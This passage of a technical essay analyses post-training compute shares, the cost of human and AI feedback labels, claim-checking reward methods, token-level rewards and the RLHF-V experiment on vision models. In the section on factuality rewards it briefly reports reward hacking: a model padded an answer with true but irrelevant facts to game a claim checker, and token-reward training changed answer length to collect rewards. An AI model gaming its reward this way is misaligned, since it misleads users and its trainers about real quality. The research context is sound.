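If a technique lifts a model to the score of one that had five times as much pre-training, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues used only published scores, so they can often give only a lower bound. For example, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT outscored GPT-3 on the TruthfulQA benchmark and two summarization datasets. GPT-3 has about 130 times as many parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, so the gain on these tests is more than 130.

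Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions. They judge that supervised fine-tuning improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in model size would, and that RLHF then added more than another 130-fold increase would. The estimate is the product of these two figures, but it is uncertain. In a footnote, they instead multiply 4 by 130 and get 520. They also suspect that the joint gain from several techniques is usually much lower than the product of their separate gains. They further call the estimate overly optimistic because it measures success by human preference, which is what the reinforcement learning optimized. They found no gain on many other language benchmarks.

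A high gain can also mean that more pre-training does little for the task. Suppose a model with 100 times the compute scores only one point higher on a test. Any technique that adds one point then has a gain of 100, even though performance has barely improved. This problem can arise with instruction following, because greater size alone does not reliably make a pre-trained model follow instructions.

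Some of the estimates also depend on extrapolation. For one mathematics model, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and calculated a gain of 1.2 million from combining better training data with a vote among several answers. They describe some of these results as implausibly high. The gain can vary with model size, and it is overstated if the larger model being compared had too little training data for its size. Researchers may also choose benchmarks that favor their technique.

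One of their estimates concerns finer feedback directly. Researchers at OpenAI had trained a verifier to rate solutions to mathematics problems. Training it on human judgements of every reasoning step, instead of an automatic check of the final answer, raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. A model with roughly 200 times as much pre-training had scored 20 points higher under the older feedback. On a straight line between these two results, 8 points correspond to a gain of

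200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

Fine-tuning the verifier took about 0.001% of pre-training compute. The estimate of the gain is rough because it comes from a line through two points. Labour cost more than compute. The data contained 800,000 step labels, which would take more than 1,100 hours to produce even at five seconds each.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in alignment was a better use of money than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. The evidence supports this for instruction following in 2022, but it does not show that preference training can replace pre-training, because RLHF built on what GPT-3 had already learned.

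### The growth since 2024

Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). InstructGPT is close to that ratio, with post-training compute equal to 1.6% of pre-training compute. According to the same analysis, this changed around September 2024, when developers found methods for training reasoning models that made it worthwhile to use much more compute in post-training.

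Post-training can rise as a share of pre-training even if spending on it does not. Epoch AI gives the example of a model like OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with $200 million spent on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. It estimates that with the new methods, the same $2 million could achieve similar performance after only $20 million of pre-training. Post-training would then go from 1% of pre-training to 10%. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the benchmark.

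Epoch AI argues that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5, so the final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. It does not estimate how GPT-5's compute was divided, but it cites an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, if pre-training stayed constant, post-training would grow from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months. Once post-training takes half of all training compute, tripling it doubles the whole budget, which is why Epoch AI expected such growth to last little more than a year.

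In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost. It argues that open models had fallen behind on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little on post-training. If "cost" means chip time, the share in FLOP is smaller. At the utilisation rates in the earlier example, 10% of the chip time would be only 4% of the FLOP.

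The denominator is also open to interpretation. DeepSeek built V3.2 by continuing the pre-training of an earlier model, V3.1-Terminus, on another 946 billion tokens. The 10% most naturally refers to all of V3.2's pre-training, including the earlier model's. If it referred only to the added tokens, the post-training budget would be far smaller.

The fully open Olmo 3 model allows an independent check. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 977,000 H100-hours, and the team counted 56 days of chip time for the project. The main pre-training run took 44.5 of those days, which leaves 11.5 for everything else. Reinforcement learning ran on 224 chips, so even if it had filled all the remaining days, it would have used about 62,000 GPU-hours, or 6.3% of pre-training. The true share was lower, since the 11.5 days also covered supervised fine-tuning, preference training and some further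 pre-training.

*Introducing Composer 1.5* (Cursor, February 2026) reports the first share above 100%. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model it had used for Composer 1, and post-training took more compute than pre-training that model. If nearly all the post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, Composer 1's reinforcement learning must already have used at least about 5% as much compute as pre-training. Cursor gives no absolute amounts and does not name the base model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the post-training run was very large or the base model took fairly little compute to pre-train.

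Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that 85% of the model's compute went to "additional training and RL". If the other 15% is Moonshot's pre-training, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot did. But the additional training probably includes more next-token prediction on code, because Cursor began with that when it trained Composer 2 from the same base. The share for post-training alone would then be lower than 85%.

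The table collects these figures. "Pfd" stands for petaflop/s-days, and a dash means that the source gives only the share.

| Model | Date | Training signal | Post-training | Pre-training | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning | 2022 | Example answers | 4.9 pfd | 3,640 pfd | 0.13% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| InstructGPT, RLHF | 2022 | Rankings of whole answers, plus pre-training text | 60 pfd | 3,640 pfd | 1.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
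| InstructGPT, both stages without pre-training text | 2022 | Example answers and rankings | 950 million tokens | 300 billion tokens | 0.31% | Davidson and colleagues (estimate) |
| Most language models | Before September 2024 | Various | – | – | About 1% | Epoch AI (estimate) |
| Olmo 3 32B, reinforcement learning | 2025 | Rewards for long reasoning chains | Under 62,000 H100-hours | 977,000 H100-hours | Under 6.3% | Calculated from the Olmo team's figures |
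| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | Automatic checks, plus a reward model for general tasks | – | – | Over 10% of cost | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks | – | – | Over 100% | Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Additional training and reinforcement learning on code | 85% of total | 15% of total | About 570% | Cursor |

The rows do not form a clean trend because they use different units and because Cursor's models are specialised tools built on general models. A company that starts from someone else's model has a strong reason to put its own compute into later stages. The increase from about 1% to more than 10% for general models is the safer comparison, though it relies on one developer's statement.

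Less information is available for the newest large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then using on-policy distillation to train a single model from all the experts. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that there are more than ten experts and that the larger version, V4-Pro, was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. A post-training figure that excluded the experts would omit much of the compute used to produce the final model.

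Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), an overview of the release, states that V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, but gives no training cost. By the 6ND rule, pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If DeepSeek again used 10% as much for post-training, that stage alone would take about three times the compute of GPT-3's entire pre-training. A FLOP count of the models also leaves out the computing needed to run test environments. To train V4 on tasks with tools, DeepSeek built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of these environments, isolated from each other, at once on one cluster.

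OpenAI published a breakdown of InstructGPT's training budget by stage, but outsiders have to estimate the budgets of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, but doesn't divide that figure into stages. No breakdown appears to have been published for Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

### How much of post-training is alignment

A large post-training budget may include no feedback on alignment. Google's mathematics model Minerva is an early example. In 2022, its developers continued training a general language model on carefully cleaned scientific papers, without using human preferences. This took about 710,000 hours on Google's own chips, compared with 7.4 million for pre-training. Davidson and colleagues count it as post-training that used about 10% as much compute as pre-training, the same share that DeepSeek reported three years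 later.

DeepSeek-V3.2 is an example of how newer post-training compute is used. DeepSeek first trained specialist models in six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general tasks with tools, coding with tools and searching with tools. It trained each specialist with large-scale reinforcement learning, then used it to generate training data for the final model. The work also covered writing and general question-answering, which are closer to what InstructGPT's labellers judged. DeepSeek also generated more than 1,800 task environments and 85,000 complex prompts to train the model on tool use.

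The final model then went through thousands of GRPO steps in a single stage that mixed reasoning, tool use and what DeepSeek calls human alignment. For reasoning and tool use, rules set the reward, based mainly on whether the result was correct, with a penalty for excessive length. For general tasks, a reward model judged each answer against criteria written for that prompt. All three share the same updates, and DeepSeek reports one budget for everything.

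DeepSeek also trained V3.2-Speciale, which it describes as its high-compute variant. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data and relaxed the length penalty so that it could reason for longer. Comparing its post-training budget with that of V3.2 would therefore not show anything about the compute used for alignment.

Cursor trains Composer to be better at coding. The company attributes Composer 1.5's improvement to more reinforcement learning and measures it on real programming problems. Some of the rewards come from automatic checks, but Cursor also updates Composer several times a day with rewards based on how users interact with it. These rewards are closer to preferences than to tests, although users mostly judge how well Composer works as a programming tool, rather than its honesty or safety.

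Alignment could take only a small part of post-training compute, according to a rough calculation. Under the earlier rule for GRPO, a run's share of pre-training compute is twice the ratio of answer tokens to pre-training tokens. InstructGPT's 256,000 answers contained at most 524 million tokens, including prompts. A preference run of that length would take 0.003% of pre-training compute for a model like V4-Pro, which had 33 trillion pre-training tokens. A run 100 times as long would take 0.3%, still a small part of a post-training budget equal to 10% of pre-training compute.

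Feedback that takes more compute would raise this share only slightly. If the reward model wrote a critique as long as each answer before scoring it, the count would rise from 12N to 14N per answer token, and the longer run's share would rise from 0.32% to 0.37%. Answer length has a much larger effect. InstructGPT's answers could be at most about 1,000 tokens long, whereas those in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning averaged 14,628. One reasoning rollout can therefore take as much compute as 15 or more preference rollouts.

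The calculation does not measure how much compute any developer used for alignment. A company might now use long reasoning chains to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or tool-based tasks to train it to stay within its permissions. Those runs could use as much compute as training for mathematics. Alignment and capability also overlap. A model that checks its sources before answering is both more capable and less likely to hallucinate.

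No developer in the table reports an alignment share for a reasoning model or one that uses tools. InstructGPT comes closest to an exception, because nearly all of its post-training aimed to make the model follow instructions helpfully, truthfully and harmlessly, but most of the compute still went into preserving older abilities. Reporting the number of answer tokens for each type of task and reward would give a useful approximation without revealing much about a developer's methods.

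### Experiments outside the final run

The shares in the table cover only the training of particular models. Developers also use compute to run experiments, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, including pre-training and post-training, made up a minority of three companies' spending on research and development compute.

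| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated training cost of the models each company released about a quarter later. The error margins are wide. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and its own estimate ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the video models, the released models' share of MiniMax's spending falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The figures measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than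 final runs, so their share of all FLOP is probably smaller than their share of spending.

This makes the ratio of post-training to pre-training a much less certain measure of what a company spends. Suppose a company has a research budget of 100 and spends 10 on its final run, with 9.9 going to pre-training and 0.1 to post-training. The published figure for post-training is then 1% of pre-training. If the other 90 is divided in the same proportions, the figure for the whole budget is also 1%. But if a fifth of the 90 goes to post-training experiments and the rest to pre-training, post-training totals 18.1 and pre-training 81.9, which raises the figure to 22%. Denain and Wu do not divide the experiments by stage, so their estimates don't show which case is closer to reality.

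Post-training experiments may take more than their proportional share of compute. According to Epoch AI, scaling up reinforcement learning for reasoning requires a lot of testing, especially on larger and newer models. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller. On a smaller scale, Ouyang and colleagues tried five learning rates, which set the size of each update, for supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model. If all five runs went to completion, they took 24.5 petaflop/s-days, more than twice as much as learning from the reward model took in the final run. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless state that their total compute, including experiments, was only a fraction of GPT-3's.

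A team that adopts a published method can skip much of this search. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies that trail the leaders to devote a larger share of their budgets to final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

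## How fine-grained labels are made and what they cost

The training budgets above include compute but not labels, and fine-grained labels can cost more than the training run. These fine-grained labels come from people who mark errors, AI models that check an answer piece by piece, or calculations that distribute one judgement of a whole answer across its tokens.

### People who mark errors

An annotator reads the prompt, the model's answer and often a reference text, then marks each faulty stretch of the answer with an error category. A program turns these marks into labels for sentences or tokens. Wages make up almost the whole cost. Finer human labels don't always cost more, since Wu and colleagues paid the same for them as for comparisons of whole answers. Labellers who also correct the errors, as in Yu and colleagues' work on images, have to write the corrections too.

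Having people mark all 800,000 answers from the earlier GRPO example would cost $1.32 million at the $1.65 per example that Wu and colleagues paid, whereas the run's 340 A100-hours cost about $510. Developers therefore ask people to label a small sample and train a reward model on it to score the rest. Nikulkov (2026) argues in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that human marking still takes too much labour for the data volumes of modern training. This objection is weaker if the reward model generalises well, because the number of human labels then doesn't have to grow with the number of answers.

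People also disagree, even about single facts, so labels for single facts contain some noise. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three annotators with full internet access judged 786 facts from AI-written biographies. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The price of a human and an AI preference

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compares prices for a simple label, a choice between two summaries of a Reddit post. The AI labeller reads 830 tokens and writes 61 tokens of reasoning. Because AI labellers tend to favour a summary for its position in the prompt, the calculation includes a second call with the order reversed. At GPT-4's prices in 2023, the label cost

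2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057,

or about 6 cents. Google's annotation service charged about 11 cents per 50 words. The post and the two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label cost about 67 cents. The estimate leaves out the training of annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeller.

Newer sources give a much wider gap. *HRLAIF* (2024) used the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with three human annotators per pair. Lambert gives typical prices as of 2026.

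| Source | Human label | AI label | Human price divided by AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 per pair | $0.06 per pair | 11 |
| *HRLAIF* | About ¥150 per prompt with nine answers | ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 per prompt with nine answers | Over 400 |
| Lambert | $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt | Under $0.01 | Over 100 |

An AI label takes very little compute. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP for the two calls in the Reddit example, which would cost less than a tenth of a cent in A100 time at 40% utilisation. Lambert expects the cost gap between human and AI labels to keep growing, because the price of human labour stays roughly constant while AI models get better for the same money.

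AI labels are cheaper than human labels but less accurate on some tasks. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, reward models trained on AI labels predicted human preferences less well than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful dialogue). Even so, language models trained with AI feedback did about as well on both tasks as those trained with human feedback, and gave harmless answers more often (88% against 76%).

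Mathematics is harder to label. The basic AI labeller in *HRLAIF* was right on only 55.6% of mathematics prompts. A multi-stage labelling process raised this to 80.0% for an extra ¥0.03 per prompt. Small AI labellers are also unreliable. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reversed the order of the two answers and found that the smallest model tested chose the answer in the same position both times in 56% of cases, compared with 18% for the largest.

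### Checking an answer claim by claim

AI labels lose much of their price advantage when the AI has to check every claim. A common method, FActScore, splits an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. A language model then judges whether a Wikipedia page supports each fact. An answer with 20 atomic facts takes 21 model calls, one to split the answer and 20 to check the facts.

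A method called SAFE checks claims with web searches instead. For each claim, a language model rewrites the statement so that it makes sense alone, checks its relevance, writes five search queries one after another and gives a verdict. Each claim takes eight model calls and five searches. Checking 20 claims takes 161 calls and 100 searches.

Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise, BAFE, which checks every claim against Wikipedia and searches the web only for those that Wikipedia doesn't support. If five of the 20 claims need a search, BAFE makes at least 31 calls. The table combines these counts with the prices, times and human agreement that the team measured on answers that did not necessarily have 20 claims.

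| Method | Model calls for 20 claims | Web searches | Price per answer | Minutes per answer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 21 | 0 | $0.021 | 0.7 | 70.0% |
| SAFE | 161 | 100 | $0.493 | 28.7 | 84.5% |
| BAFE | At least 31 | 5 | $0.067 | 7.2 | 89.3% |

A SAFE check costs 49 cents, nearly as much as the human preference label from 2023. The extra calls add little benefit, since BAFE agreed with people more often at a seventh of the price, although its own developers ran the comparison. They found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned duplicates or snippets without enough context. FActScore tends to reject true claims that are missing from the one Wikipedia page it consults. For example, it rejected a correct statement about a film's director because the page about one of the actors didn't mention it.

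*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) adds claim checking to PPO and uses the model being trained as its own judge. One prompt splits the answer into claims. A second prompt compares each claim with retrieved documents, and a third rates how informative the claim is, so an answer with 20 claims takes 1 + 2 × 20 = 41 model calls. A program then finds the words in the answer that match each claim and assigns the truthfulness reward to the last of those words.

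A training run on 10,000 questions took under 24 GPU-hours. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average share of supported claims on three test sets rose from 63.8% to 66.8%. Summing the same judgements into one reward per answer gave 65.1%, and one reward per sentence gave 65.5%. The finer reward required no extra judging, because the program only placed existing judgements more precisely. Part of the gain may come from the model answering more selectively, since it answered 59% of the biography prompts after training, down from 73%.

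The result also depends on the judge. With the weaker DeepSeek-V2-Lite as judge, the same model reached only 64.3%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may approve its own errors when it judges itself. The retrieved documents should reduce this risk but can't remove it, because the model still has to interpret them correctly.

Claim checking doesn't have to produce a dense reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, give each answer a single reward:

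reward = true claims / (all claims + 1) + λ log(1 + true claims) + μ · b.

Here b is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, while λ and μ set the weights. As a baseline, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a binary reward, which reduces the check against retrieved documents to one of two values.

The last two terms in the formula discourage answers that exploit the checker. A model can achieve perfect precision with one true claim, so the middle term rewards detail. The last term discourages adding true but irrelevant claims. In an early experiment, a model asked who the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes was said almost nothing about him, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Checking only whether each claim is true cannot detect this.

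Chen and colleagues also cut the checking time from about two minutes to under five seconds per answer by running web searches in parallel and sending requests in batches to several copies of a 70-billion-parameter model. The number of claims to check stayed the same, so any saving in compute is much smaller than the saving in time.

Claims can also be checked against documents before reinforcement learning starts. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample eight answers per question from the base model and check each claim against ten retrieved Wikipedia documents. They put the supported claims in a checklist for that question, and use both supported and refuted claims to train a small reward model to predict whether a claim is true. During reinforcement learning, the program compares new answers with the checklist and runs the small model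 on their claims, without searching for documents.

This preparation requires checking as many answers as a GRPO run with eight answers per question would generate in one pass. The checklist saves compute when developers use it for more passes, larger groups or repeated runs. Its main weakness is that it contains only facts the base model has already stated, so it gives no credit for true facts the model learns to express later.

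### Token rewards from whole-answer labels

Several methods derive token rewards from existing large collections of whole-answer preferences, without new human labels. ABC, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the reward model's score among tokens in proportion to the model's attention weights. These weights measure how strongly the last token, where the score appears, draws on each earlier token. If the score is 2 and a token has 5% of the attention, that token's reward is 0.1.

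ABC needs no further training or model calls. But attention weights are never negative, so if an answer's score is positive, even a false date in it gets a positive reward.

A model trained with DPO also implies a reward for every token. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reward in the DPO equation splits into one term per token:

token reward = β log [π(token) / π_ref(token)].

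If the reference model gave a token a probability of 10% and DPO training lowered it to 2%, the token's reward is −0.16 with β at 0.1. Scoring takes a pass through both models, or 4N FLOPs per token instead of 2N. The DPO loss depends only on the sum of the token rewards over the answer, so training doesn't ensure that an individual token's reward is right. In Nikulkov's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, a DPO-style reward model picked the preferred answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 90.3% for an ordinary reward model.

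*TLCR* (2024) uses one GPT-4 call per preference pair. GPT-4 reads the prompt and both answers, then rewrites the rejected answer with as few changes as possible. A program compares the two versions and labels tokens that GPT-4 deleted or replaced as negative, the new tokens as positive, and all others as neutral. *TLCR* then trains a 7-billion-parameter discriminator on these labels to estimate the probability p that a token is positive. The token's reward is 2p − 1, so p = 0.9 gives a reward of 0.8 and p = 0.5 gives 0.

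The discriminator's training data contained about 45,000 pairs. If each rewrite took 1,000 tokens of input and 200 of output, the labels would have cost about $1,900 at GPT-4's 2023 prices. Once trained, the discriminator scores all the tokens of an answer in a single pass.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10, the model trained with these token rewards averaged 5.04, compared with 4.68 for PPO with one reward per answer. PPO with whole-answer rewards learned from GPT-4's rewrites averaged 4.21, which suggests that the extra GPT-4 data alone doesn't explain the gain. The discriminator matched 81.4% of the token labels in a test set, but those labels also came from GPT-4's edits, so the figure doesn't measure agreement with people.

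Token rewards can also give the model a reason to change the length of its answers. *TLCR* found that the model wrote longer answers to collect more positive tokens when trained without negative rewards, and shorter ones when trained without positive rewards.

Nikulkov changes the training of the reward model itself so that its score at each token approximates the final score expected from the text so far. An ordinary reward model is trained only on its score at the last token, and its scores at earlier tokens are close to noise. Temporally coherent reward modelling adds two penalties to the usual loss, the squared difference between each token's score and the final score, and the squared difference between the scores of neighbouring tokens. Both penalties treat the later score as a fixed target.

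The method needs no new labels and no additional model. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy at picking the better answer after seeing only the first half of each rose from 52.0% to 74.3%, while accuracy on full answers stayed at about 90%. In one example, an answer listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, and the score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered.

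Derived scores still locate errors less well than the best models trained on labels for individual steps. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, an 8-billion-parameter temporally coherent model scored 44.9 out of 100. DPO-implied rewards scored 43.2 and attention weights 24.7. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 73.5, although some similar-sized models trained the same way scored below 45. Training data matters too, since a temporally coherent model trained on general preferences instead of mathematics scored only 23.7.

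A token's contribution to the final score is the score at that token minus the score at the previous one. The contributions from any token onward add up to the final score minus the score just before that token. This sum is the advantage that PPO already calculates with its value model, so a temporally coherent reward model can replace the value model.

By the earlier count, this lowers PPO's compute from 20N to 12N per token. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s, step time fell from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds and peak memory from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes. Nikulkov says the software leaves room for further savings. The frozen version, which saved this time, scored about as well as ordinary PPO on a separate reward model. In a direct comparison by an AI judge, a version with low-rank adapters also matched ordinary PPO, but it saved only memory. Both versions still gave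 the actual reward only at the last token, so the experiment did not test whether denser rewards improve the model.

### What scoring adds to a training run

Suppose a language model with N parameters writes an answer of L tokens. A judge with M parameters processes T tokens per answer, counting everything it reads and writes in all its calls. Generation takes 2NL operations and judging takes 2MT, so

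judging / generation = (M / N) × (T / L).

An ordinary reward model as large as the language model takes about as much compute to run as the language model itself. In a model of width 4,096, each extra score from the same pass takes about 8,000 operations per token, compared with 1.6 × 10^10 to run an 8-billion-parameter model on that token. Using k separate reward models instead of one adds k − 1 passes, or 2N(k − 1) operations per token, where N is the number of parameters in each reward model.

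Each call to an outside judge raises T. The table applies the formula to GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter model and an assumed 800 tokens per judge call. GRPO takes 10N per token before scoring.

| Scoring method | Answer length in tokens | Judging divided by generation | Total per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, one score per answer | 500 | 1 | 12N |
| One reward model, a score at every token | 500 | 1 | 12N |
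| Three reward models | 500 | 3 | 16N |
| The language model judges 20 claims in 41 calls | 500 | 66 | 141N |
| A 70-billion-parameter model checks 20 claims in 21 calls | 500 | 294 | 598N |
| The language model judges 20 claims in 41 calls | 15,000 | 2.2 | 14N |

Claim checking takes most of the compute when training on short factual answers. It adds only about a fifth to the compute when the model writes a long reasoning chain and the judge checks just the 20 claims in the final answer. Labelling reasoning steps by sampling continuations from each one also multiplies compute, but through extra generation. The gap in chip time is usually smaller than the gap in FLOP, because judge models process much more text than they generate. Software can also reuse computation for text that many prompts share.

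The most compute-intensive method in the table uses 598N FLOP per token, so the 400 million answer tokens in the earlier GRPO example take 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 50 times as much as with an ordinary reward model, but only 0.27% of pre-training compute.

A team that buys its judging from outside services can pay much more. At the prices Zhao and colleagues measured, checking all 800,000 answers would cost about $17,000 with FActScore, $54,000 with BAFE and $394,000 with SAFE, compared with $510 for the chips. Checking 20,000 answers with BAFE would cost $1,340. A reward model trained on those results could then score every later answer using 2N FLOPs per token, though it may become less accurate as the language model's answers become less like the ones BAFE checked.

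## Segment-level corrections for models that describe images

A method that needs few human labels can save money even if each label takes longer to make. RLHF-V (Yu et al., December 2023) was an early test of this idea on vision-language models, which write text about images. Later work on hallucinations has kept some parts of the method and cast doubt on others.

### The weighted loss

The roughly 1,400 training examples pair the model's original answer with its corrected version, which DPO treats as the better one. Ordinary DPO counts every token equally, but Yu and colleagues give more weight to the tokens in corrected segments:

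log π(y|x) = (1/N) · [ Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ · Σ log p(corrected tokens) ].

Here x is the image and prompt, y is the answer, and γ is the weight on corrected tokens, set to 5. N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. Dividing by N keeps longer answers from getting higher scores. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

In the earlier dog example, the correction changes three words. If each word and full stop is one token, the two-sentence description has 16 tokens. N is then 13 + 5 × 3 = 28, and the three corrected tokens carry 15/28, or 54%, of the weight. With equal weights, they would carry 19%.

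Ordinary DPO already concentrates on the corrections to some extent. Its loss depends on the difference between the two answers' scores, and every token before the first correction has the same probability in both, so those tokens cancel out. In the example, this removes the whole first sentence from the calculation. Words after a correction don't cancel exactly, because they follow different text. This partial cancellation suggests that the weight of five should matter less than the percentages above imply.

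### Eight GPU-hours

The model in the experiment was Muffin, which combines an image encoder with Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA. Yu and colleagues updated all of Muffin's parameters and went through the data seven times, which took less than an hour on eight A100 chips. *LLaMA* (2023) gives 135,168 A100-hours for pre-training the 13-billion-parameter model, so the fine-tuning took less than 0.006% as many GPU-hours.

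Even eight hours seems longer than necessary for so little data. Seven passes over 1,400 pairs amount to 19,600 answers. If each answer takes 250 tokens, including the image and prompt, DPO's 8N operations per token come to 5 × 10^17 FLOP. One A100 could perform that in a little over an hour at 40% utilisation, so the run either finished well within the hour or used its chips inefficiently.

The ratio leaves out compute on both sides. It counts LLaMA's pre-training but not the later stages of building Muffin, which used 180 million image-text pairs and 1.1 million instructions. Including those stages would lower the share. The eight GPU-hours also leave out evaluation and trial runs. They may exclude a round of fine-tuning on VQAv2, a public set of short questions about images with human answers, but the reported time has no breakdown.

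The largest cost that GPU-hours omit is labour. At Wu and colleagues' rate of $1.65 per example, the labels would cost $2,310, or more if writing corrections takes longer than marking errors. The chips would cost $12 at $1.50 an hour, and pre-training the LLaMA model at the same price would cost about $203,000. With labour included, the feedback stage would cost more than 1% as much as pre-training, although it uses only 0.006% as many GPU-hours.

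### What the 34.8% measures

The abstract of the RLHF-V paper reports that the method cut the base model's hallucination rate by 34.8%. That figure is a relative reduction and covers only errors about objects. Yu and colleagues had people check answers to 146 image questions, and the share with an object error fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share with a hallucination of any type fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 26%.

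The other main test, Object HalBench, shows a much larger reduction. The model describes in detail 300 photographs from COCO, a public collection with labels for common objects. ChatGPT extracts the objects each description mentions, and a program compares them with the labels. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. The test misses wrong counts, positions and colours, which helps explain why the result looks much better than that of the human evaluation.

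RLHF-V scored slightly better than GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, which had a rate of 13.6%. But GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per answer, so it had more chances to make a mistake. In the human evaluation, which covered all error types, GPT-4V did better, with hallucinations in 45.9% of its answers.

One result is harder to explain by shorter answers. Vision-language models often mention objects typical of a scene, such as a person in a street, even when the image doesn't show them. Yu and colleagues compared how often models hallucinated ten common objects in a given scene with how often they hallucinated the same objects across all images. The rate was on average 1.7 percentage points higher in the matching scene for RLHF-V, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA 1.5, a widely used open model. The corrections may have taught RLHF-V to rely less on what a scene usually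 contains.

### Where the improvement came from

Yu and colleagues also trained versions without some parts of the method. The table shows how many answers, out of 146, contained each type of error, calculated from their percentages.

| Training | Any error | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, unchanged | 109 | 49 | 24 | 38 |
| VQAv2 fine-tuning only | 95 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
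| Corrections with ordinary DPO | 84 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| Corrections with weighted loss (RLHF-V) | 81 | 32 | 11 | 21 |
| RLHF-V with random image cropping | 87 | 27 | 20 | 21 |

The number of answers with an error fell by 28 in total. Fine-tuning on VQAv2, which involves no preferences or corrections, accounts for 14 of the 28. Training on the corrected pairs with ordinary DPO accounts for another 11, and the weighted loss for only three. A rate near 55% on 146 answers has a standard error of about four percentage points, or six answers, so the effect of the weighted loss could easily be chance.

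The weighted loss contributed nothing to the 34.8%, because standard DPO left the same number of answers with object errors. The weighted loss left fewer position errors than standard DPO but more number errors. It also divides each score by N, which standard DPO doesn't do, so even the three-answer difference may not come from the weight of five.

Image cropping had a larger effect than the weights. Many training programs randomly crop images to add variety. This can remove an object that the text mentions, which teaches the model to describe things that aren't in the image. Cropping raised the number of answers with an error from 81 to 87.

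The corrections themselves helped, especially with objects, where VQAv2 fine-tuning had no effect. Most of the value of fine-grained feedback in this experiment came from how people made the pairs, and little came from using the locations of the corrections in the loss function.

### Two hundred corrections against 2,200 rankings

Yu and colleagues compared corrections with ordinary rankings by training the same base model on 2,200 human preferences from LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier project. About 200 corrected answers were enough to reach a similar hallucination rate.

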